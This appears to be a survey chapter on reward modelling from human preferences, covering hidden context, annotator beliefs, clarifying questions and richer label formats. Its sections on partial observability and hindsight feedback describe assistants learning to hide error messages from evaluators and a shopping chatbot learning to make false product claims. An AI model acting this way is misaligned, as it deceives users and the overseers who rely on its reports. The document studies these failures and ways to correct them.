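Stored information about the user is another source of context, but a true preference may not apply to every request. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping the stored preference and the request the same and changing the situation. For example, a user who normally wants short home workouts might ask for a plan while training for a weightlifting contest, and the assistant should then set the preference aside. The benchmark offers four replies: one follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without saying so, and one answers a different question. It can therefore distinguish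 an assistant that sets a preference aside from one that only mentions it.

Ghate and colleagues say that collecting such profiles requires the user's explicit permission, and that users should be able to inspect and delete them. They also warn that a system that is easy to steer could push people towards particular ideological positions. A reward model that follows its context more closely gives more power to whoever writes that context. For example, an operator who could edit a user's profile could reverse the reward without changing any preference labels.

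The chatbot can also ask users about their preferences. Handa and colleagues' system calculates which question would reveal the most and has a language model put it into plain words. In their user studies, the system did better than existing methods.

In the exercise-plan example, a chatbot that assumes the most likely context, a healthy knee, recommends the gym programme, which is worse than the home sessions by 0.25 on average. Recommending the home sessions to everyone avoids the injuries but gives the healthy 75% a plan that is worse for them by 1. If the chatbot asks about injuries first, both groups get the right plan, and the average is 0.75 higher than with home sessions for everyone. Asking is therefore the best policy unless users' annoyance at the question outweighs this 0.75 gain. Reward models trained on thumbs-up data may still discourage asking because they are biased against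 clarifying questions.

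## When annotators were never shown the context

An annotator who doesn't know whether a beginner or a serious athlete is asking for an exercise plan has to guess. This is withheld context, and it affects the labels differently from hidden context, which the annotator sees but the reward model doesn't. With hidden context, each annotator chooses knowing the context, and training averages over those choices. An annotator who lacks the context instead averages over the possible users before choosing.

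Suppose plan A is worth 2 more than plan B to a beginner and 2 less to an athlete. Annotators who guess that 70% of users are beginners estimate an average gap of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose A 69% of the time. Annotators who know each user choose A 88% of the time for beginners and 12% of the time for athletes. If 70% of users really are beginners, that comes to 65% overall.

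| | Share choosing A | Fitted gap | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% beginners, annotators guess 70% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% beginners, annotators know each user | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 40% beginners, annotators guess 70% | 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 40% beginners, annotators know each user | 0.42 | −0.31 | −0.40 |

A correct guess does not harm the average, and it gives a more accurate gap than pooling informed annotators' choices, because pooling shrinks the gap. But if only 40% of users are beginners, the label favours the wrong plan. More labels would only make the estimate of the 0.8 gap more precise, and the votes cannot reveal the mistake because the first and third rows contain the same data. With a drift penalty of 0.1, optimal reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of plan A by about 3,000, whereas using the true average gap would divide them by about 55.

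### Errors that lean one way

Judges without context seem to err towards calling advice on health and money safe. If annotators' guesses were instead wrong in random directions, some of the errors would cancel out across prompts.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a profile written by someone who works in health care or finance. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the typical rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the rating stayed at 5 or rose to 6. Without a profile, o3 was apparently rating the advice for an average user.

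Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same pattern in real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the risk of 5,657 health conversations from 427 users, with and without a profile drawn from each user's earlier conversations. In each country, adding the profile changed 25–26% of low-risk ratings to high-risk, but only 6–10% of high-risk ratings to low-risk. Ratings of fitness conversations changed most, with the share rated high-risk rising from 28–38% without profiles to 55–68% with them.

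Neither study had clinicians check the ratings, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be quicker to see danger. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the profiles of less vulnerable users didn't lower their ratings. The judges were AI models, so human annotators might err less or differently. However, an annotator who sees only the prompt knows no more about the user than an AI judge without the profile did.

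### Telling evaluators who is asking

A developer can give annotators the missing facts or invent plausible ones. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried the second approach in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test chatbots, and three language models classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. For each of these prompts, the models wrote about nine follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question was whether the user has hypertension. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user. People who checked a sample considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

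The researchers compared three pairs of chatbots, with three people judging each pair of responses. In the first condition nobody saw the context, in the second only the evaluators saw it, and in the third the chatbots saw it too. The second condition is the best test of how withholding context from evaluators affects their judgments, because the chatbots still answer the prompt without it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won and the percentage of ties.

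| Chatbots | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash / tie | 40 / 49 / 11 | 41 / 51 / 9 | 39 / 53 / 8 | 54 / 46 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B / tie | 59 / 38 / 4 | 46 / 36 / 18 | 47 / 47 / 6 | 45 / 55 / 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large / tie | 39 / 54 / 7 | 37 / 50 / 13 | 55 / 39 / 6 | 47 / 53 / 0 |

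The context changed the AI judges' favourite in all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had been almost level without it. It didn't change people's favourite in any pair. The clearest effect on people was that they reported more ties in two of the pairs, while the AI judges almost stopped reporting ties. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check whether each response meets the stated requirements, which magnifies small differences.

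When the chatbots saw the context as well, people preferred GPT-4o to Gemini by 53% to 33%, reversing their earlier preference. But the responses had also changed, so GPT-4o may have been better at using the context.

Context also made evaluators agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the share of judgements that matched the majority for that pair of responses. For people it was 66–71% without context, 71–75% when only the evaluators saw it and 74–76% when the chatbots saw it too. Only one of the six increases for people was statistically significant, whereas all six were for the AI judges. The starting level for people was very low, since three people answering at random, with ties making up 10–20% of their answers, would score about 65–69%.

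Evaluators also gave reasons for their choices, which GPT-4o classified. With context, the share of reasons based on surface qualities such as style, tone and length fell by 5–7 percentage points. Part of these effects may come from the procedure, because evaluators who saw the context had to check both responses against every answer in it before choosing. A checklist could make judgements more consistent and more focused on content even if the facts on it were unimportant.

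Invented context can also skew training because the invented users may not resemble the real ones. If 70% of the invented users are beginners and the reward model sees only the prompt, it will favour plan A even if only 40% of real users are beginners. Developers should therefore give the reward model the same context as the annotators, so that the preferences it learns from don't depend on information hidden from it.

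### When the system knows more than the evaluator

In the exercise example, the chatbot doesn't know who is asking either, so training gives it a plan for the wrong average user. A system that knows more than its evaluator can do something worse, because training can reward it for exploiting the difference. (*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the system can't observe things such as the user's goals and beliefs.)

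Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed evaluators who see only part of what an assistant did. Write s for everything that happened, o for the part the evaluator saw and G(s) for the true value of what happened. The *belief matrix* B has a row for each possible o and a column for each possible s. Each entry, B(s | o), is the probability the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. The evaluator then values what they saw at:

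V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s

The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(V(o) − V(o′)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the evaluator's estimates in place of the true values. Ordinary training does not model the evaluator's beliefs and assigns V(o) to the events that actually happened. If each course of events always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited data would therefore learn how good each course of events looks to the evaluator, up to a constant.

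In their main example, an assistant installs one program, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second that depends on it. Success with the second program adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which subtracts 1 more if the installation fails. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, either the assistant never tried to install it or the attempt failed and the assistant hid the error.

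The table covers two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| Assistant's policy | Case 1, true value | Case 1, apparent value | Case 2, true value | Case 2, apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
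| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Don't try | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that hides errors, because the evaluator partly mistakes hidden failures for decisions not to try. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better than the best policy would because the evaluator overestimates it more. In the second case, the assistant should leave the second program alone, but a silent log looks suspicious, so training selects an open attempt that will probably fail. They call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up true value to avoid being underestimated. In another example, an assistant writes a long log that the evaluator dislikes reading, only to prove that an installation worked.

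Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't look the best. For any policy:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The result also applies to DPO because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

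The theory assumes that evaluators choose according to the formula and that their beliefs don't adjust to the assistant's habits. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not be fooled on average, but real evaluators know less. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

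### Correcting for the annotator's beliefs

A developer who knew the belief matrix could look for true values that explain the votes, instead of treating V(o) as the truth. The votes may not be enough to determine those values, however. In the exercise example, let a be the gap for beginners and b the gap for athletes. If annotators think 70% of users are beginners, their votes show only that:

0.7a + 0.3b = 0.8

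The true values of 2 and −2 fit this equation, but so do 0.8 and 0.8, which would make plan A better for everyone. Even if the developer learned that only 40% of users are beginners, the votes wouldn't show which plan is better on average. Lang and colleagues call the remaining freedom the *ambiguity*. It consists of all the changes to the true values that average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. (They count only changes that could come from rewards for individual states.)

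A second kind of prompt can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some users mention that they have never been to a gym, and annotators are 95% sure they are beginners. The annotators then see a gap of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8. If the plans have the same values for both kinds of prompt, the two equations have only one solution, a = 2 and b = −2.

The correction can fail if the developer is wrong about what annotators believed. If the developer thinks annotators guessed 60% beginners on the original prompt, when they guessed 70%, the same votes give a = 1.94 and b = −0.91. The estimated average gap for a population with 40% beginners is then 0.23 instead of −0.4, so the developer would still choose the wrong plan. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the values, but an error of ten percentage points is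 apparently too large here.

In the installation example, some ambiguity remains even when the developer knows the annotators' beliefs exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The votes therefore determine only an average of the values of these two outcomes, and a reward function that fits the votes perfectly could still give a very high value to success with error messages suppressed.

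Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases. Ordinary training selected the wrong policy in all four. Training with the correct beliefs selected the right policy in three, but the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The problems were tiny, and the learner knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly.

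### Beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so a complete belief matrix is unrealistic. Lang and Forré suggest modelling beliefs about *features*, the properties that matter to the evaluator. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand was gripping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training treats their approval as approval of putting the hand there. A developer who knew what they believed could treat it as approval of gripping the ball.

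In this model, the evaluator multiplies the believed strength of each feature by that feature's value and adds the results to reach a judgement. The developer can work out what everything is worth if combinations of the believed strengths can reproduce every set of true strengths that could occur. This condition is sufficient, and prior knowledge about the values can make up for missing observations.

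Lang and Forré illustrate this with code whose relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the only vulnerability in the samples is one that the evaluator misses. The evaluator then believes that feature has zero strength in every sample, so the feedback is compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding one sample in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes this ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the original one.

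A few well-informed judgements might help to interpret many poorly informed ones. If some prompts mention a knee injury, annotators' choices on those prompts could show how heavily they penalize strain on a healing knee. A reward model could then apply that penalty for other injured users, but only if its input included their injuries.

The developer still has to know which features the evaluator considers and how strongly they believe each is present. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. They haven't tested this, and their main theory assumes that evaluators report exact values instead of choosing between options.

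### Asking the user

The chatbot can also ask for the missing fact, but ordinary comparisons make the benefit of asking hard to judge. An annotator who compares a clarifying question with a finished exercise plan doesn't see the better plan that the question would lead to.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses this with *double-turn preferences*. Annotators answer the clarifying question, read the chatbot's next reply and judge whether the completed exchange did what they wanted. This also leaves less context hidden, because the annotators supply the answer themselves. But their answers may not be typical. If few annotators have injured knees, the data will contain few conversations in which asking about injuries changes the plan.

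Asking helps only if the chatbot uses the answer well. If 40% of users are beginners, giving everyone plan B causes each beginner a loss of 2, so the average loss per user is 0.8. If the chatbot asks first and then picks the right plan with probability q, the average loss is 2(1 − q). Asking is therefore better only if q is above 0.6, even if users don't mind the question. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies the answer after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. The chatbot also has to decide when to ask, since a request that is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026).

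Even detailed answers may leave out something important. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either the facts professionals considered most relevant or those people said they would be most likely to mention. The safety rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point below the rating from a judge without context. The order of the facts made no significant difference, partly because the two lists were similar.

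### Judging after the outcome

Annotators don't have to predict the effect of advice if they can see what happened afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this *hindsight feedback* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the available ones had it.

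With ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. During training, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell, because the chatbot learned to make false claims about the products. With hindsight feedback, an AI model first simulated the outcome of the customer's decision, such as whether the television met the requirement, and the simulated customer then gave a judgement.

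Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm. The simulation can remove the incentive to mislead even if it is imperfect. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, a false claim can affect the customer's decision but not the simulated quality of the product.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The true-value score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

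| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned the outcome, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. This is strong evidence for hindsight feedback when an outcome is easy to verify. However, the participants were shopping to meet a requirement they had been assigned, and the chatbots had learned from simulated customers.

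Exercise advice is harder because its effects can take months and depend on the user's body. A simulator that doesn't know about the knee surgery could repeat the annotator's mistake and predict that the barbell programme will go well. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture a long chain of causes and effects.

Real follow-up ratings avoid the simulation but are difficult to collect. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), only 71 of 182 conversations had both an immediate and a later rating. Some participants changed their minds after running code the chatbot had written, or after checking its advice with other people or websites. Trust was the only quality whose ratings changed significantly, and it usually fell. The evidence for this change is weak (p = 0.045, with several qualities tested). The other 111 conversations bring back the problem of missing judgements,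 because users who return to rate advice may have had different results from those who don't.

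## Which extra labels explain a split vote

If 60% of annotators choose exercise plan A and 40% choose plan B, at least three different populations could have produced the vote. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and choose it six times in ten. Or 60% might firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. Or 20% might firmly want A while the other 80% are indifferent and guess, splitting their votes evenly.

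If everyone leans slightly towards A, a reward gap of 0.41 describes them well. If people are divided, the chatbot should offer both plans or learn what each user wants. If most people are indifferent and the rest prefer A, plan A suits everyone.

Asking the same people again would show which population is the real one, but collecting more votes from new people would not. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Someone with a firm view always gives the same answer. In the mostly indifferent population, where 20% have firm views and 80% choose at random, the average probability of a repeated answer is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

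| Population | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | A / B / tie, if ties are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A | 0.52 | 0.52 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| Divided | 0.52 | 1.00 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| Mostly indifferent | 0.52 | 0.60 | 20 / 0 / 80 |

A tie option exposes the indifferent population immediately, but it can't distinguish the other two.

### What a forced choice leaves undetermined

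*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out exactly how much a split vote leaves open. Define a person's lean as their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities then describe a population's view of one pair:

- M is the average lean, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 vote.
- V is the variance of the lean between people, and measures lasting disagreement.
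- H is the share of answers that would have been "tie" or "cannot say" if the annotator had not been forced to choose.

If each person gives one anonymous forced choice, unlimited votes determine M and nothing else. Any values of V and H (neither can be negative) fit the votes perfectly as long as:

H ≤ 1 − |M|

V ≤ 1 − H − M²

These limits exist because someone who would answer "tie" half the time can lean at most 0.5 in either direction. For a 60–40 vote, hidden ties (H) could make up 0 to 80% of answers, and lasting disagreement (V) could range from 0 to 0.96 − H. The three populations are corners of this region, at (V, H) = (0, 0), (0.96, 0) and (0.16, 0.8). So if two populations produce the same votes but require different actions, any rule that uses only the votes will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

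Asking the same person twice determines V, which is twice the difference between two disagreement rates:

V = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

That is 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96 for the divided population and 2 × (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.16 for the mostly indifferent one. A tie option determines H. The table shows what each format cannot determine about a 60–40 vote.

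| Answer format | Lasting disagreement, V | Hidden ties, H |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | 0 to 0.96 − H | 0 to 0.8 |
| Forced choice, asked twice | Known | 0 to 0.8 or 0.96 − V, whichever is lower |
| One choice with a tie option | 0 to 0.96 − H | Known |
| Both | Known | Known |

Repeats alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of all annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Together they split 60–40 and give the same answer when asked again 60% of the time, just like the mostly indifferent population, but none of them is indifferent. A tie option alone is also ambiguous. If 20% of answers are "A" and 80% are "tie", a fifth of people may always prefer A, or everyone may prefer it a fifth of the time.

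### When the theorems apply

The theorems hold without the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for rewards, as long as a person's two answers are independent given their lean. Memory breaks this independence. If everyone leans slightly to A, but 30% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, self-agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.66. The formula then gives V = 0.29, even though there is no lasting disagreement. Waiting longer between the questions helps, unless people's tastes change in the meantime.

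Another assumption is that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either plan. If the indifferent 80% picked the longer plan, B, three times in four, A would get only 40% of the votes, even though the other 20% of people preferred A and nobody preferred B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* assumes equal chances because that is the most favourable case for forced choice.

Knowing V doesn't explain why people differ. Lasting disagreement could come from different values or from different readings of the instructions, as it did among the psychiatrists. H also combines indifference, incomparability and ignorance unless annotators have a separate button for each.

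The number of labels needed depends on which populations the developer wants to tell apart. If five people judge the same pair twice and all five repeat their first answer, a slight shared lean is unlikely, since it would produce that result only 4% of the time. Telling a slight shared lean from mostly indifferent guessing takes about 150 repeated choices on the same pair, because the chance that a person repeats their answer is similar in both cases (0.52 and 0.60).

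The paper tests its formulas only on simulated votes. For each pair, the program used 512 ordinary votes, plus up to 64 repeated choices and 64 answers with a tie option, to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise or ask for more information. With ordinary votes alone, its decisions were close to chance, and it needed both kinds of extra label to make all three decisions reliably. The proven guarantee requires far more labels, about 9,100 repeated choices and 36,000 ordinary votes for one such pair at 95% confidence. No developer would collect that many, so in practice repeats are better for measuring lasting disagreement across a whole dataset than for diagnosing single pairs.

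### Choosing from three responses

A developer can know that a disagreement is lasting without knowing what each type of person wants. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether a developer can recover the mix of types when each person answers only once. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between people.

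Suppose the only feature is how hard an exercise plan is, with a light plan at −1, a moderate one at 0 and a hard one at 1. Half of users give this feature a weight of w and like hard plans, and the other half give it −w and like light ones. The two halves cancel out on any pair of plans, so the vote is 50–50 whatever w is. We therefore can't tell from comparisons between two plans whether users have strong, mild or no preferences, but we can tell by asking them to pick the best of three.

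| Weight, w | Vote on any two plans | Best of three: light / moderate / hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| 1 | 50–50 | 38 / 24 / 38 |
| 2 | 50–50 | 44 / 12 / 44 |

The moderate plan is nobody's favourite when w is above zero, so its share falls as people feel more strongly. A vote between two plans does not show how strongly people feel. This is also true when opposite groups of equal size make up only part of the population, because their votes still cancel.

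To show that three options are enough in general, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that economists proved in 2012. With unlimited people, one pick from three per person determines the whole distribution of weights, and nobody has to rank the other two. The theorem has several conditions:

- People choose according to the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
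- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The responses people see are unrelated to their type.

Randomly assigning prompts to paid annotators can satisfy the last condition. Feedback from ordinary users probably doesn't satisfy it, because people who like hard exercise will ask for harder plans.

An alternative is to record which pairwise choices came from the same person. In the example with w = 2, someone who picks the hard plan over the moderate one also picks the moderate plan over the light one 79% of the time, compared with 50% if w is zero. But fully working out one person's weights takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and a language model's reward could depend on thousands of features.

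The researchers tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The method alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The table shows how often the best-fitting model predicted each personality's choices.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
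|---|---|---|---|
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Types inferred, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred, best of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

A third option helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still much closer to guessing than to the accuracy possible with known types. Some of the gain may also arise because picking one response out of three settles two comparisons at once. In another simulation, based on national opinion polls, each user made 32 choices between two answers. Inferring types worked about as well as knowing them (71–77% against 70–78%), but a single model for everyone scored 68–75%, so there was little to gain from using types.

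### Response times

People usually decide faster when they feel strongly, so an annotator's response time can add information to the choice itself. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, describes this relationship. Evidence for A over B builds up at a speed equal to the person's reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary and B when it reaches a lower one. With boundaries at ½ and −½, the chance of choosing A is σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

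*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a simple consequence of this model. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

Δ = ½ × (average choice) / (average time)

At a reward gap of 1, for example, people choose A 73% of the time, so the average choice is 0.46. The average time is 0.23 units, and ½ × 0.46/0.23 equals the gap of 1. At a gap of 3, the average time falls to 0.15.

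The paper shows that a simplified one-layer network can't always adapt to new types of people from choices alone, but can if it also gets response times. This limit comes from the network, not the data, since unlimited choices by one type on varied pairs determine that type's rewards, because the log-odds of each vote give the reward gap. Response times help because they turn the gap into a simple ratio that the network can use.

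The experiments used both the simplified network and GPT-2, a small but complete language-model architecture. In the food study, 42 people chose between pairs of gambles over snacks, and the model saw 16 example choices before each prediction. "New" types had different preferences from those in the training data.

| Test | Choices only, familiar types | Choices only, new types | With times, familiar types | With times, new types |
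|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified network | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped a lot with new types in the simulations but somewhat reduced accuracy on familiar ones. The gain on real food choices was smaller but still useful, at about seven percentage points, though it was about two with only four examples.

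The ratio works when everyone in the average has the same preferences, but it can fail for a mixed population. In the student-grant example, where the true average gap is 1.2, the ratio gives −0.44, which is no better than the −0.34 from an ordinary fit.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each choice according to its response time before averaging. With the boundaries above, a choice made in 0.05 units counts as 8, one made in 0.1 units as 3, and one made in 0.25 units as 0.3. They prove that, with the right weights, each person's expected contribution equals their reward gap. The average over any mixture of people is then the true average gap, which is 1.2 for the student grant. Each person can be anonymous and answer only once. If the developer doesn't know where the boundaries are,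 the method estimates them from how rare very fast answers are.

Their test on real people used 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted each of the 98 participants' preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how well each method recovered this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, adding response times raised the similarity between the estimate and the average only slightly, from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 means a perfect match in direction.

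Neither paper tests comparisons of chatbot responses, which are a harder case. An annotator might spend a minute reading two exercise plans and one second deciding between them. Even a small fixed delay matters, because a choice made in 0.05 units but recorded as 0.1 counts as 3 instead of 8. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for such delays, but reading time also varies with the length of the text and with the reader. The method would also treat careless clicks as strong preferences because they are fast. It assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so a careful person with a strong need would seem to care less than they do.

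### Comparing the formats

None of these papers measured what the extra labels cost, so the last column of this table is a rough guide based on the work involved.

| Extra label | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | Whether a person's choices on different pairs follow a pattern | Whether they would repeat a choice | Very low, but needs privacy safeguards and several choices per person |
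| Same question again | How much disagreement is lasting | Hidden ties, and what people want | One more judgement, after a delay |
| Tie option | Indifference | Whether the remaining disagreement is lasting | Almost none, but fewer pairs have a winner |
| "Cannot say" option | Incomparability or lack of knowledge | Which of the two it is, without a follow-up question | Almost none, but fewer pairs have a winner |
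| Strength scale | Slight or firm preferences | Whether people use the scale in the same way | A few seconds |
| Best of three | The mix of unrecorded types | Ties, and the type of someone who picks a compromise | One more response to generate and read |
| Response time | Strength of preference, even from anonymous people | Whether a fast answer was firm or careless | Almost none to record |
| Written reason | The criterion or the user the annotator had in mind | Whether the reason really drove the choice | The most time, plus the work of classifying the answers |

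(Asking whether each response is acceptable, or whether it passes a quality threshold, adds information about single responses instead.)

A strength scale could separate all three 60–40 populations with one question, if people answered it consistently. Slight preferences on both sides would suggest a shared lean, and strong ones would suggest division. Developers already collect such ratings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the HelpSteer2-Preference project used them as margins or weights in the Bradley-Terry loss. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) suggests response times as another measure of strength. Using them could reduce the number of comparisons needed. A developer who collects both could check whether people decide faster when they answer "much better".

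Written reasons are the only format in the table that could directly reveal withheld context, such as an annotator's guess that the user is an athlete. But people can easily invent reasons, as the choice-blindness experiment showed, so it makes sense to ask for them mainly on pairs where the disagreement has persisted through repeated questions.

Annotator identifiers, tie options and "cannot say" options take little enough effort to use on every pair. Identifiers are useful even when each person makes few choices. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each choice to just one other by the same annotator is enough to correct DPO approximately, but not exactly, for differences between people.

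Repeated questions cost more, but a developer can estimate the average V from a sample because the formula for V also holds for averages over many pairs. If the developer takes 1,000 pairs from across the dataset and, for each pair, asks one annotator twice and a second annotator once, the average V will have a margin of error of about 0.09. That is precise enough to show whether lasting disagreement is common before the developer pays for a reward model that tries to learn each person's tastes.
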